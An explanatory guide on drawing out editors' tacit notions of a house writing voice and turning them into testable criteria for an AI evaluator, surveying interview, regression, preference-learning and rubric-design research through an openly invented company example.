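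In that case the analyst understood the words but could not fit them with what he already knew. At other times he could not make sense of the words at all, or saw two plausible meanings. All of these prompt a question, so the danger lies in settling on one meaning that is wrong. A mother who wanted an automatic baby swing asked for "something that can change". The analyst thought she meant the frequency of the rocking and carried on. Only a later remark about sequences of movement revealed that she meant the direction.

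The researchers found that more than 90% of the ambiguities led to something that the customer had not said or that neither side had known. That figure deserves little weight because the analyst was one of the researchers, the team classified its own interviews, and Ferrari and colleagues describe the work as a vision rather than a rigorous study. They also acknowledge that the method can't uncover knowledge that the customer never comes near in conversation.

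Many ambiguities go unnoticed during the interview. In *Interview Review*, Ferrari, Spoletini and colleagues had two reviewers listen to ten interviews in which students played the analyst and the customer. The reviewers stopped the recording whenever the customer's words seemed ambiguous, noted the time and wrote down the question they would have asked. When one customer said "I can do quick text as well", the analyst didn't question it, but a reviewer wrote, "What is quick text?" Of the 82 ambiguities the study counted, 46% were caught only by the reviewers.

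In a later experiment with 42 students, both the analyst and another reviewer listened to the recording. *Interview review* (Ferrari and Gnesi, 2018) reports that 68% of the ambiguities were found during this review and 32% during the interview itself. The two listeners also noticed significantly different ambiguities, so it is worth having both review the recording. Reviewing takes time. In the earlier study, one reviewer needed 5 hours for 2 hours and 37 minutes of recordings, and the other needed more than eight and a half. The invented company has only three editors to interview, so it can make time for this. Its evaluator will interpret every word without checking what was meant, as the analyst did with the baby swing, so the company should clear up any ambiguous word before putting it in the rubric.

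### Watching the work

Some knowledge never comes up in conversation, however careful the questions. In *Knowns and Unknowns*, Sporsem, Hatling and colleagues (2023) studied the surveyors who inspect ships for DNV, a maritime services company that was replacing the surveyors' software. The software's developers had held a three-day workshop with 50 surveyors and tested designs with them every two or three months, but still felt they didn't understand the job. The researchers interviewed nine people, three of them surveyors, and followed surveyors at work for more than 80 hours, which included crawling through storage tanks and climbing crane towers.

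A few minutes after boarding one ship, a surveyor decided to check every light certified for use in explosive environments, and found numerous faults. When the researchers asked why, he mentioned experience and what he had noticed on boarding, and concluded, "I get this gut feeling." He said that people could learn this only through years of experience. But the researchers had been walking around ships with the surveyors and could list some of the clues behind such feelings. A rubric writer can use clues like how fresh the paint was, how tidy the deck was, what condition the lights were in, and whether the captain and crew seemed stressed.

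The observations also contradicted some of what the surveyors had said. In interviews, they simplified and generalized their work, leaving out how often they had to adapt to events on board. DNV had added a chat function to its software, hoping to save the surveyors' discussions of difficult problems for others to learn from, but they used it for simple questions and telephoned each other about the hard ones. Editors may well do the same, in which case their most informative discussions of borderline drafts were spoken and left no record.

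Sporsem and colleagues wrote an experience report, so they did not test whether spending the same 80 hours interviewing surveyors would have worked as well. People may also change how they work when someone is watching. An observer would see less of an editor's work than a surveyor's, because much of editing is silent reading. Recording the editor's screen while she thinks aloud would probably be more useful.

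### AI interviewers

All of this takes skilled people a lot of time, and several research teams have tried giving part of the interviewing to language models. Shen, Singhal and Breaux (2025), in *Requirements Elicitation Follow-Up Question Generation*, began with 14 interviews about how people find apartments, restaurants, hiking trails and clinics. At 20 points in these interviews, they had GPT-4o write a follow-up question based on the preceding conversation. Online participants rated either the model's questions or the human interviewers' for relevance, clarity and informativeness, and the two sets of ratings did not differ significantly.

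The researchers then listed 14 common interviewer mistakes, such as accepting an unclear answer. An experienced analyst checked 30 of the original questions against this list and judged that 21 had failed to draw out tacit knowledge. The analyst and GPT-4o each wrote replacement questions to avoid particular mistakes, and raters preferred GPT-4o's in 87 of 128 pairs. Nobody answered the replacement questions, so the experiment shows only that a model can write questions that look good to outsiders. It also compared the model with only one analyst.

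Korn, Gorsch and Vogelsang (2025), in *LLMREI*, had a chatbot conduct whole interviews. The participants, mostly computer science students, read a description of a ski resort or a hair salon that needed software, then answered on behalf of the business in 33 interviews. With a three-sentence prompt, GPT-4o drew out about 61% of the requirements fully and another 13% partly. Reviewers found about as many mistakes as in earlier interviews by trained students. A longer prompt with advice on interviewing reduced the mistakes but drew out fewer requirements.

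The participants were passing on facts they had just read, which is much easier than explaining a norm they had never put into words. In one exchange, the chatbot asked a participant how a customer would make a booking. The participant wasn't sure and asked for help, so the chatbot described the process step by step. An editor who can't explain "not us" might accept a fluent explanation in the same way, and the rubric would then contain the model's idea of good writing instead of hers.

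Another option is to give a human interviewer an AI assistant. *AI-assisted Script Management for Requirements Elicitation Interviews* (Singhal, Carvalho and Breaux, 2026) studied 21 interviews in which a model wrote the script, tracked which topics had come up and suggested follow-up questions. It compared these with 22 interviews by people who had taken a one-hour class and written their own scripts. The AI-written scripts scored 92.8 out of 100 on a rubric of good practice, and the human-written scripts scored 74.8. Interviewers with the assistant asked 3.4 follow-up questions per topic, compared with 1.2 for those without it, but they covered fewer topics.

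The groups differed in training as well as assistance, so Singhal and colleagues do not attribute these differences to the AI alone. The assisted interviews were also much longer and produced fewer goals for the software per turn of conversation. Of the assisted interviewers, 86% found the topic tracker useful, but only 48% found the suggested questions useful. The interviewers used 28 of the 140 suggested questions word for word.

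AI interviewers may be most useful when there are many people to interview. The system in *Evidence-Traceable Dynamic Interviewer Architecture for Expertise-Adaptive Qualitative Interviews Using Local LLMs* (2026) completed 246 interviews about the use of language models at work, asking 3,690 follow-up questions adapted to each employee's expertise. Korn and colleagues also expect the greatest benefit with large numbers of people. They would keep human interviewers for sensitive or complex cases, which would include interviews with three editors who worry about their jobs.

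Models newer than GPT-4o would probably ask better questions. But these studies mostly asked people about their habits, their wishes or a description they had just read, so it is still unclear how well a chatbot would draw out an editor's taste. At the invented company, a model could more safely act as a second reviewer that lists the words in each transcript with more than one plausible meaning.

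### Turning "too eager" into a testable statement

At the invented company, the colleague who will write the rubric shows the longest-serving editor a draft she rejected. (The conversation and its numbers are also invented.) The draft announces a new feature: "We're so excited about your new dashboard! Take a look, and tell us you love it as much as we do." He asks what is wrong with it, and she says it's too eager.

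He assumes that she means the exclamation mark and asks whether the draft would pass without it. She says it wouldn't. His mistake has ruled out the easiest criterion to write, which would have been wrong. He asks which words she would cut first, and she points to "tell us you love it". Then he puts next to the draft an approved email that begins, "We're delighted to say that exports now finish in seconds." He asks why she passed it when it sounds eager too. After some thought, she says the company can be as pleased as it likes, but it shouldn't ask the customer to be pleased too, as the draft does.

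He tries out a rule: an email must not ask customers for praise or enthusiasm. Would a link to a feedback form break it? No, she says, because people can use the form to complain. What about "We hope you like it"? She hesitates, and says she would allow that in an announcement but never in an email about a price rise. He marks the phrase as a borderline case to show the other two editors, and writes down:

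> The email does not tell customers how to feel about the company's news or ask them for praise. A neutral request for feedback is acceptable.

He then reads the 100 drafts he is allowed to see and finds 15 that break this rule. The editors had rejected 14 of them. The other one asks customers to vote for the company in an industry award. When he shows it to the editor, she says that an email like that can hardly avoid breaking the rule.

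## Inferring the norm from choices and edits

The invented company's rule about praise came from a conversation, and its author checked it against past drafts only afterwards. Someone can also start by collecting the editors' verdicts, without asking for reasons, and then look for rules that would produce them. This doesn't require the editors to put their norms into words, but many different rules may fit the same verdicts.

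Robyn Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, traces the idea to a 1923 article by Henry Wallace, later US vice-president. Wallace suggested using a statistical model to analyse "what is on the corn judge's mind".

### Fitting weights to ratings

Psychologists call this method policy capturing. A judge rates a set of cases, a researcher records the features of each case, and a regression finds the weights that come closest to reproducing the ratings:

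rating = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + error

Each *x* is a feature, such as 1 if an email answers the customer's main question first and 0 if it doesn't. Each *b* is the number of points that the feature adds or takes away. Suppose an editor at the invented company rates 40 drafts from 0 to 10, ten of each kind, with these average ratings:

| | No extra apology | Extra apology |
|---|---|---|
| **Answer comes later** | 4 | 3 |
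| **Answer comes first** | 7 | 6 |

Answering first adds 3 points with or without the apology, and an extra apology subtracts 1. The regression would give a starting value of 4 and weights of 3 and −1. Real drafts aren't divided so evenly, so the regression has to estimate the effect of each feature while holding the others constant. If the editors only pass or fail drafts, a logistic regression does the same for the probability of a pass.

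A model that adds up points can imitate the results of editors' judgment even if editors don't think that way. In 1960, the psychologist Paul Hoffman called such a model a "paramorphic representation" of the judge.

The number of features has to stay small. Dawes reports that a regression needs 15 to 20 cases per feature before its weights predict new cases better than equal weights would. The 100 drafts that the invented company set aside for writing its rubric can therefore support five or six features. The interviews are a good source of candidate features.

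### Comparing two drafts

Ratings cause trouble when one editor's 6 is another's 8. Asking which of two drafts is better avoids this, and a similar formula then gives the probability of each choice:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β·(xA − xB)))

Here xA and xB list the features of the two drafts, and β lists the weights. The dot means multiplying each difference between the drafts by its weight and adding up the results. This is a form of the 1952 Bradley-Terry model, which AI developers still use to train models on people's preferences.

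Suppose answering first has a weight of 1.2 and an extra apology a weight of −0.4 (both weights are invented). Draft A has both features and draft B has neither.

1. The drafts differ by 1 on each feature, so the weighted difference is 1.2 − 0.4 = 0.8.
2. exp(−0.8) is about 0.45.
3. The probability that an editor prefers A is 1 / 1.45, or 69%.

Without the apology, A would win 77% of the time. To fit the model, software adjusts the weights until the model gives the highest possible probability to the choices people made. With only one feature, the weight can be calculated directly. If editors pick the draft that answers first in 77 of 100 pairs that are otherwise alike, the weight for answering first is ln(77/23), or about 1.2.

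This formula uses only the differences between the drafts. If both contain an extra apology, we can't learn anything about apologies from the choice between them. Comparisons also don't show whether either draft is good enough, since an editor can prefer A to B and still reject both. A company that wants to screen drafts needs some pass-or-fail verdicts to set the passing threshold.

### Stated weights and inferred weights

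Inferred weights offer a check on what people say in interviews. Suppose the longest-serving editor at the invented company divides 100 points among five features according to how much they matter to her. The colleague writing the rubric then fits a model to her verdicts on the 100 drafts and scales the size of its weights to add up to 100 as well. (All these numbers are invented.)

| Feature | Points she gives | Points her verdicts imply |
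|---|---|---|
| Contains a joke | 40 | 12 |
| Main news comes first | 20 | 40 |
| Asks for praise | 20 | 30 |
| Extra apology | 15 | 13 |
| Over 150 words | 5 | 5 |

Either column could be wrong. She may overstate how much jokes matter because bad ones are memorable. The model's estimate may be imprecise because few of the drafts contain jokes. Or she may object to jokes only when the news is bad, and the model has averaged those emails with cheerful ones where a joke did no harm. The rubric writer can now ask her about three drafts with jokes that she passed, which is better than asking how much jokes matter.

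The same comparison can show where an AI evaluator's preferences differ from people's. In *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation*, Mittal, Shar and colleagues (2026) collected developers' choices between two AI-written pieces of code in three settings, with about 500 pairs or more in each. A language model marked which piece did better on each item of a rubric. The researchers then fitted one logistic regression to the developers' choices and a separate one to each of 13 AI evaluators' choices.

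The weights differed significantly on eight items. For example, when developers asked for code in a chat, they preferred shorter explanations than the evaluators did. When a tool completed code inside a developer's own file, the evaluators gave too little weight to clarity. Mittal and colleagues suggest that clarity may depend on factors such as team conventions, which aren't shown in the code given to the evaluator. The best evaluators agreed with the developers only 6 to 18 percentage points more often than chance. Newer models may do better overall, but they still have no access to unwritten team conventions.

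### Why a model of a judge can beat the judge

A regression fitted to a person's judgments often predicts the true outcome better than the person does. Psychologists call replacing the judge with such a model "bootstrapping". Dawes describes a 1970 study by Lewis Goldberg in which 29 clinical psychology judges tried to tell neurosis from psychosis using personality test results. For 26 of them, a linear model of their own judgments was more accurate than they were. In another study, psychology students at the University of Illinois predicted other students' first-year grades from ten measures, and each was less accurate than the model of their own predictions.

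Karelaia and Hogarth (2007), in *Determinants of linear judgment*, combined results from 259 judgment tasks in 78 papers. On average, people's judgments had a correlation of 0.55 with the true outcome, and models of their judgments had a correlation of about 0.64. The following equation helps explain the gap:

accuracy = G·Rₑ·Rₛ + C·√((1 − Rₑ²)(1 − Rₛ²))

- **G** measures how well the judge's weights match the ones that really predict the outcome. Its average was 0.81.
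- **Rₑ** measures how predictable the outcome is from the recorded features (0.79).
- **Rₛ** measures how consistently the judge applies the weights (0.80).
- **C** reflects anything useful that the judge knows and the linear model leaves out (0.05).

A model applies its weights consistently, so Rₛ becomes 1 and its accuracy is G·Rₑ. With these averages, losing the judge's extra knowledge lowers accuracy by only about 0.02, while perfect consistency raises it by about 0.13. The exact size of the advantage is uncertain. *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making* argues that earlier reviews did not properly correct for problems such as measurement error.

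A regression fitted to an editor's verdicts removes her inconsistency but keeps her biases. If she is harsher before lunch, her mood is unrelated to any feature of the drafts, so the regression treats its effect as error. If she marks down every draft that uses British spelling, the regression gives British spelling a negative weight and applies it to every later email. Averaging the verdicts of three editors with the same bias would produce the same weight.

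Consistency may not be the whole explanation. At the University of Oregon, Dawes compared three ways of predicting how faculty would later rate graduate students. The admissions committee's own ratings correlated 0.19 with the later ones, although that comparison covered only 23 of the 111 students. A regression using test scores, grades and the selectivity of the student's college reached 0.38. An equally weighted sum of those three measures reached 0.48. In an earlier report, *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor*, Dawes argued that even linear models with random weights were superior to real judges. A model of a judge may therefore do well mainly because it uses sensible features and counts each in the right direction, with the judge's exact weights adding little.

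For rubric writers, this suggests that choosing the right criteria matters more than fine-tuning their weights, and that giving each criterion one point is a reasonable start. It also suggests having experts choose and score the criteria and using a formula to combine the scores. Dawes argues that experts are much better at choosing and recording information than at combining it. He cites a study in which doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease. The doctors' overall ratings of severity did not predict how long the patients lived, but a regression on the individual features they had recorded did.

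A house voice differs from all these examples because it has no outcome independent of the judges, such as a grade or a survival time. A draft is "us" only because the editors say so. In the abstract of *General Conditions for the Success of Bootstrapping Models*, Camerer says that models of judges improve slightly on the judges under almost any realistic conditions, and recommends them especially where the true outcome is missing or vague. For the invented company, the nearest thing to a true outcome is probably the verdict the three editors would reach together after a careful second reading. A model might predict that verdict better than any one editor's first reaction does, but the company would have to test this.

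Linear models can also fail when the researcher records features badly. In a 1976 study, 43 loan officers judged which of 60 firms would go bankrupt. They were right about 74% of the time and models of them about 72%, the only published case Dawes knew of in which the models did not beat the people they modeled. Goldberg reanalysed the data after rescaling some highly skewed financial ratios, and 72% of the models then beat their officers. Linear models work best when a feature always pushes in the same direction, whatever else is true of the case. A joke can help an announcement but ruin an outage email, so "joke in an email with bad news" would be a better feature than "joke".

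### From comparisons to written criteria

A regression can only weigh features that someone has already thought of, but a language model can read the drafts and suggest features itself, in words that can go straight into a rubric. In an early example, *Calibrating LLM-Based Evaluator*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 draft scoring criteria from examples that experts had scored, keep the criteria whose scores agreed best with the experts', and revise them using the examples it had scored wrongly. On one set of news summaries, this raised the average correlation between GPT-4's scores and the experts' from 0.58 to 0.64.

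#### Inverse Constitutional AI

Constitutional AI is a training method in which a language model gives feedback according to a written list of principles, called a constitution. Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, reverse it by starting with the feedback and searching for the principles. Their data are pairs of texts, each with a record of which one somebody preferred. The algorithm has five steps:

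1. A language model reads each pair and suggests several principles that could explain the choice, such as "select the more polite output".
2. Software groups principles with similar meanings.
3. It keeps one principle, chosen at random, from each group.
4. A language model applies each remaining principle to every pair, and says whether the principle favours the first text, favours the second or isn't relevant.
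5. The algorithm discards principles that don't help to reproduce the choices or that apply to fewer than 10% of pairs. It ranks the rest by right answers minus wrong ones and keeps the top few.

The researchers first tried this on 30 pairs built from three arbitrary principles, including preferences for cats over dogs and for lemon over raspberry ice cream. The algorithm often found principles close to the originals. They then derived principles from people's choices in 65 pairs of AI answers and tested them on another 65 pairs. These principles made almost no difference because GPT-4o already made most of the same choices.

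The result changed when the researchers reversed every choice, making the answer people had rejected the "preferred" one. GPT-4o agreed with 27% of the reversed choices without principles and 66% with them. The older GPT-3.5-Turbo did no better than chance, even with the same principles. A house norm probably lies between the original and reversed choices. Inferred criteria should help the invented company most where its editors' taste differs from the model's, and little where they agree.

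When Findeis and colleagues left out the steps that test and filter the principles, performance fell on every dataset, more than when they removed any other part of the algorithm.

#### Auto-Rubric

*From Implicit Weights to Explicit Rubrics* (Xie, Huang and colleagues, 2025) does the testing earlier, using a method called Auto-Rubric. A language model writes criteria for a single pair of responses, and a judge then uses them to choose between the two. If the judge picks the response that people rejected, the model revises the criteria and tries again, up to ten times. The method processes pairs in batches of ten and puts the surviving criteria into a common pool.

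To cut the pool down, software turns each criterion into a list of numbers representing its meaning and looks for the subset with the highest "coding rate":

coding rate = ½ log det(I + EᵀE / (ε²n))

E holds the numbers for all *n* criteria in the subset, and ε is a tolerance that the researchers set at 0.5. The formula measures how varied the criteria are as a set. If each criterion's numbers form a vector of length 1, a single criterion has a coding rate of about 0.80. Adding an exact duplicate leaves the rate at 0.80, and adding an unrelated criterion raises it to 1.10. The software repeatedly adds the criterion that raises the coding rate most. The process stops when new batches bring almost no improvement, and a final step arranges the criteria under five headings.

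The process stopped after 70 pairs, with about 60 criteria. On RewardBench2, a test of whether evaluators can pick the better response, these criteria raised the accuracy of a small open model, Qwen3-8B, from 74.4% to 80.9%. A specialized evaluator built on the same model and trained on 26 million pairs scored 78.2%. However, another trained evaluator averaged 90.9% across four tests, compared with 88.9% for the best rubric-guided judge. With Qwen3-8B, Inverse Constitutional AI averaged 84.5%, almost the same as Auto-Rubric's 84.6%.

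The invented company could collect seventy pairs, but the study's pairs and tests cover general conversation, reasoning, coding and safety. Xie and colleagues warn that criteria from general chat may miss the nuances of specialized fields. The coding rate also favors criteria that differ from the others, whether or not they are important. A criterion based on a minor dislike of semicolons would raise the rate considerably in a pool of criteria about tone.

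#### OnlineRubrics

Some faults appear only after the rubric is in use. Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues (2025), in *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, give the example of a rubric for answers about testing for carbon dioxide, which awards nine points for mentioning that limewater turns milky. An answer that adds an irrelevant fact about solubility still gets full marks. Their method, OnlineRubrics, updates the rubric while a model is training on it:

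1. Start with criteria that people have written for a question.
2. Generate eight answers from the model in training and eight from an earlier version of it.
3. Have a second language model compare them in pairs, list differences that the rubric doesn't cover, and turn these into weighted criteria.
4. Merge duplicates, which leaves about eight new criteria.
5. Score the answers with the old and new criteria together, update the model, and repeat.

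For general questions, the researchers trained on 1,500 prompts with more than 15,000 human-written criteria. On AlpacaEval, a test of how well models follow instructions, the model won 46.4% of comparisons when trained with the human-written criteria alone and 55.0% when OnlineRubrics added to them. It won 48.1% when the second model looked at answers one at a time instead of in pairs, so looking at two answers together seems to bring out criteria that a single answer doesn't.

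A language model, not a person, compares the answers in OnlineRubrics, so the new criteria reflect the model's idea of quality. The method is therefore a poor source for a house norm as it stands. The invented company could borrow step 3 and have a model list the differences between two drafts, but an editor would have to say which draft is better and which differences matter.

#### How well the methods compare

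*PReMISE* (Roy, Pujari and colleagues, 2026) tested several of these methods on the same data. Each method that learns from preferences derived its rubric from 1,000 pairs, and AI judges then used the rubric to predict people's choices on 3,000 new pairs. Averaged over four datasets and three judges, accuracy was 68.7% with Auto-Rubric and 67.5% with Inverse Constitutional AI. AutoRule and CritiQ, which also learn from preferences, fell in between. So did AgentEval, at 68.2%, even though it starts from a task description and never uses anyone's preferences.

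The AgentEval result suggests that, for general preferences, much of what these methods learn is already common knowledge. The invented company should therefore check that an inferred rubric predicts its editors' verdicts better than its baseline, the language model's list of criteria.

The first version of Roy and colleagues' own method reached only 65.0% accuracy. It favoured criteria on which the two responses often differed, but some of these did little to predict which response people preferred. Length is the clearest example, since responses often differ in length but people may prefer the longer one only about half the time. When the researchers kept only criteria that usually favoured the preferred response, accuracy rose to 68.6%. Their rule is to merge two criteria only if no response could score high on one and low on the other, which is also useful for anyone editing a rubric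 by hand.

*Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026) extends the approach to a model that judges images as well as text, using preference pairs to write and check its criteria. *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (2026) found that rubrics a model writes from the prompt alone, without sample responses, can make a judge less accurate than it is with no rubric. This seems to conflict with AgentEval's good score, though AgentEval writes one rubric for many prompts. A company should at least include "no rubric" among the options it tests.

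### Learning from edits

Every edit is also a comparison, since the editor had the writer's version and chose to send out her own instead. The two versions usually share most of their features, so the difference between them is easier to interpret than the difference between two unrelated drafts. Editors also make these choices in their normal work, with no extra effort.

The invented company can match the drafts in its editors' inboxes with the emails that its publishing tool stored. The rubric writer takes 400 emails from the year before the 300 drafts, so that he doesn't see any of the held-out set. He then works through them as follows:

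1. He lines up the two versions of each email, sentence by sentence.
2. He sets aside corrections of fact, such as a wrong time for the end of an outage, because these have nothing to do with voice.
3. A language model describes each remaining change in a few words, and he groups similar descriptions.
4. For each group, he counts how often the editors made the change and how often they had the chance and left the text alone.
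5. He takes the most consistent changes to the editors and asks what they have in common.

The fourth step prevents the most obvious mistake, which is to infer a rule from the deletions alone. Suppose the editors deleted the word "simply" 22 times but left it in 61 times (again, the numbers are invented). Reading the two groups side by side, he notices that most of the deleted ones came before a step that customers might find hard, as in "simply reinstall the software". The likely norm is that an email shouldn't make the work it asks of a customer sound easier than it is. A ban on "simply" would have been wrong most of the time, and it would have missed "all you need to do is reinstall the software".

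Edits can mislead in ways that verdicts don't. As with comments that moderators leave up, a sentence that an editor left alone isn't always one she approved of. The editor prefers the edited version to the original, but it may still not be good. A heavy rewrite changes many things at once, so it's hard to tell which one prompted it. And because the edited version is always treated as the better one, anything that editors routinely add will look like a preference. If they paste a legal footer into each email, an algorithm could infer that good emails have footers. *Open Rubric System* (2026) warns that criteria drawn from chosen and rejected responses can similarly pick up accidental features of how the pairs were made.

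### Choosing the next question

Past choices and edits may leave two rules equally plausible. More examples from the archive won't separate them if the rules agree on nearly every draft. Looking for a case where they disagree and asking about it is more efficient.

Suppose the invented archive fits both "no jokes in outage emails" and "no exclamation marks in outage emails", because writers who joke also tend to use exclamation marks. A language model can write two versions of an outage email, one with a joke and no exclamation mark, and one with an exclamation mark and no joke. An editor should prefer the second version with a probability of, say, 90% if jokes are the problem, but only 10% if exclamation marks are. Her answer changes the odds between the rules by a factor of nine. Starting from even odds, one answer makes the rule it supports 90% likely, and a second answer supporting the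 same rule, on a new pair, makes it almost 99% likely.

If both rules predict the same answer on a pair, the editor's answer would not change the odds, however hard she found the choice. The same is true of a pair that she would find evenly matched under either rule. A system that picks questions only because it is unsure of the answer can waste her time on such pairs.

These calculations assume that one of the two rules is right. If the editor likes or dislikes both versions, the true rule is probably something else, and the sensible next step is to ask her about it as in an ordinary interview. The model's written examples also need checking before she sees them, because if the version with the joke is also longer, she may be responding to its length.

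### Where inferred rules go wrong

The most serious failure is omitting a relevant feature because nobody thought of it. Karelaia and Hogarth found signs that judges were using information that researchers had not recorded. The signs were stronger when judges had to find the relevant cues themselves (average C of 0.13) than when researchers supplied them (0.03). Editors reading a draft also have to find the cues themselves. They may know that an outage is the third that month, or that the customer nearly cancelled last week. A regression that lacks this information will treat its effect as noise or attribute it to a correlated feature. Drafts that the model gets badly wrong are therefore worth showing to an editor, who may be able to name what is missing.

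Correlated features cause a different problem. If nearly every draft with a joke also has an exclamation mark, the data can't show how much each contributes to the editors' rejections. The regression may give all the weight to either one and predict the editors' verdicts equally well. This does no harm while writers keep their habits. But if the company starts using a language model that jokes without exclamation marks, an evaluator that learned the wrong rule will begin to pass bad drafts. The held-out set can't reveal this error because it comes from the same writers and has the same correlation. Testing the evaluator on drafts written to contain only one of the two features does reveal it.

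Rules can also fit by accident, especially when a language model proposes hundreds of them. Suppose it proposes 400 rules unrelated to an editor's taste, each with a 50% chance of matching any given choice. With nine choices, about eight of those rules will match at least eight of the nine by luck. With 65 choices, practically none would match the same share. Testing rules on new examples quickly exposes most accidental ones, but Findeis and colleagues derived personal principles for two people from 9 and 12 choices, too few to set any aside for testing, so those principles are better treated as guesses.

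A rule can fit people's choices well and pass testing without being what anyone had in mind. Findeis and colleagues generated lists of principles from people's ordinary choices between AI answers, and some lists included a preference for verbose or redundant responses. These people probably didn't set out to reward redundancy. Longer answers may have contained more of what they wanted. The researchers say their method can show which principles match a set of choices, but not which ones people actually used.

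At the invented company, the model's best-fitting suggestion is that outage emails should be under 120 words. The rule matches the editors' decisions on 41 of the 50 outage emails among the 100 drafts (another invented figure). The rubric writer shows the rule to the editor who handles most outage emails. She says she has never counted the words in an email, and long drafts usually fail because the writer spends two paragraphs explaining the company's servers before telling customers whether they have lost any data. The rubric writer replaces the word limit with what she said.

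## Writing criteria that an AI evaluator can apply

The editors at the invented company describe their voice as "warm but not chummy". They know what they mean, but an evaluator would have to guess. The colleague writing the rubric now has interview notes, edits and a list of inferred rules, and he wants to replace the phrase with criteria that an outsider could check.

He begins with "chummy", because the rejected drafts show what it covers. Most of the drafts that the editors call chummy either joke about something that has gone wrong or expect customers to share the company's excitement. "Warm" is harder, so he asks each editor for the warmest email they remember approving. The three emails they choose contain hardly any friendly words, but each explains what the news means for the customer's day. He writes three yes-or-no criteria (these and all the samples are invented):

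| Criterion ("yes" is a pass) | Exception | Passes | Fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the news is bad, the email does not joke about the problem or play it down. | It may say that the effect was small, if that is true. | "The billing page was down for 40 minutes. No payments were lost." | "Our billing page took a little nap this morning." |
| The email does not tell customers how to feel about the company's news or ask them for praise. | It may make a neutral request for feedback, or ask for votes for an award. | "We're delighted to say that exports now finish in seconds." | "Tell us you love it as much as we do." |
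| The email says how the news affects the customer's own work. | The news affects nobody's work, such as a new office address. | "Invoices you sent this morning may arrive late." | "We have resolved an incident affecting the billing service." |

Roy and colleagues check criteria for five properties that are also useful here. A criterion should measure one thing and not contradict itself. An evaluator should be able to judge it from the text and any context provided. The criterion should also give concrete conditions for high and low scores and make clear where it stops applying.

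The first invented criterion is doubtful on two of these counts. First, it covers two different faults, joking about a problem and playing it down. The rubric writer keeps them together for now because the editors reject both for the same reason. Second, the exception depends on whether the effect was small, which nobody can tell from the draft email, so the evaluator will also need the engineers' report on the outage.

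### Yes or no, or a scale

A yes-or-no criterion asks the evaluator to judge one thing at a time. Malaquias (2026) argues in *Prosa*, a test of language models on real chats in Brazilian Portuguese, that such verdicts are easier to get than one overall score, which requires a model to weigh many qualities at once. Yes-or-no questions seem to help people too. Chen and colleagues describe one study in which breaking graded scales into yes-or-no checks significantly improved agreement between raters, and another in which human evaluators agreed more once they had a checklist.

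A scale can record how far a draft misses a criterion, which a yes-or-no judgment can't. An editor can tell a slightly chummy draft from a dreadful one, and a company needs that difference if it wants to rank drafts or see whether a writer is improving.

Models may not use the whole of a rating scale. In *Evaluating the Evaluator*, Murugadoss, Poelitz and colleagues had several models score the logical correctness of answers from 1 to 5. Only GPT-4 gave low scores to bad answers, while the others consistently rated illogical answers as very good. If nearly every answer gets a 4 or a 5, a five-point scale gives little more information than a yes or no, though it looks more precise.

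The invented company only wants to screen drafts, so a yes-or-no answer is enough. If it later needs a scale, it should describe every level and give an example of each, as it did in its first attempt at scoring tone.

### Few criteria or many

Splitting a judgment into many small checks makes each check easier, but the evaluator can overlook what an answer leaves out. *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels* (Zhang, 2026) shows how this happens. Evaluators compared an answer with a reference answer and decided whether the reference supported it fully, partly or not at all. Many of the test answers were correct but contained only half of what the reference did, so the right verdict was "partly".

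In one version of the instructions, the evaluator had to break the answer into claims and check each one against the reference. On one set of questions, GPT-4.1 spotted only 16% of the half-complete answers this way, because every claim in them was true. A single overall judgment, with a rubric that mentioned completeness, was 7 to 16 percentage points more accurate across four models. Breaking up the reference instead and checking whether the answer covered each part worked best on those questions, beating the overall judgment by 12.5 to 21 points.

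Which method did better depended on the task. When the wrong answers were common misconceptions, checking the answer claim by claim did at least as well as the overall judgment. Checking claims also did better on 60 cases that Zhang labeled personally, using a looser standard of completeness. Omissions matter a great deal in an outage email, which can make only true statements and never mention that customers lost data. The checklist should therefore come from what the editors expect to find, not from what the draft contains.

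Whether the evaluator sees all the criteria together also matters. In *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement*, Huynh, Shelby and colleagues (2026) compared models' scores with people's for grading school essays and judging how well AI answers followed instructions. They measured agreement about which of two pieces was better, with 1 as perfect agreement and 0 as none. On the instruction task, GPT-4o's agreement with people was 0.17 when it answered all the yes-or-no questions at once and 0.46 when it answered each in a separate request. Answering them together made it lean heavily towards "yes".

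Even the separate questions did worse than a single overall score, which reached 0.54. On essays, GPT-4o usually agreed better with people on the separate criteria when the overall rubric was complicated, and on the single score when it was simpler. Huynh and colleagues conclude that splitting a rubric doesn't guarantee higher agreement, and that the result depends on how complex each judgment is and how the scores are combined.

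The invented company needs only three requests per draft to check its three voice criteria. Thirty criteria would need more, and they would probably overlap. In *RubricRAG* (Dhole, 2026), a model writing medical criteria often produced one that rewarded sending a patient to hospital and another that penalized failing to, which counts the same thing twice. The rubric writer can catch such pairs with Roy and colleagues' rule for merging criteria.

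### General or case-specific

The more specific a criterion is to the case, the more information an evaluator has to judge with. Dhole used criteria that physicians had written for HealthBench to test how well AI evaluators could tell a physician's answer from a bad one. The evaluators had no rubric, five general qualities such as accuracy, 37 criteria shared among many questions, or criteria written for the question at hand. They did best with the criteria written for the question. With coarser criteria, both answers often passed, so they tied.

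The bad answers make this result look stronger than it is. A model wrote them to satisfy criteria for other, randomly chosen questions, so an evaluator using the criteria for the actual question can easily reject them. The drafts that trouble the invented editors, by contrast, are on the right subject but slightly wrong in manner.

General criteria only need to be written once, but they can apply to fewer prompts than they appear to. Roy and colleagues found that criteria from Auto-Rubric, a method for inferring rubrics from comparisons, applied to only 3% of prompts on average in one dataset.

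Most company emails belong to a few types, such as outages and price rises, so the rubric writer can keep the three voice criteria for all emails and add a short list for each type instead of writing new criteria for every email. Each added criterion also states when it applies, as in "When the news is bad", so that the evaluator doesn't look for a problem in a cheerful announcement. If the rubric uses points, the total should exclude any criterion that doesn't apply, because counting it as a pass would give some drafts unearned points.

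### With or without anchor examples

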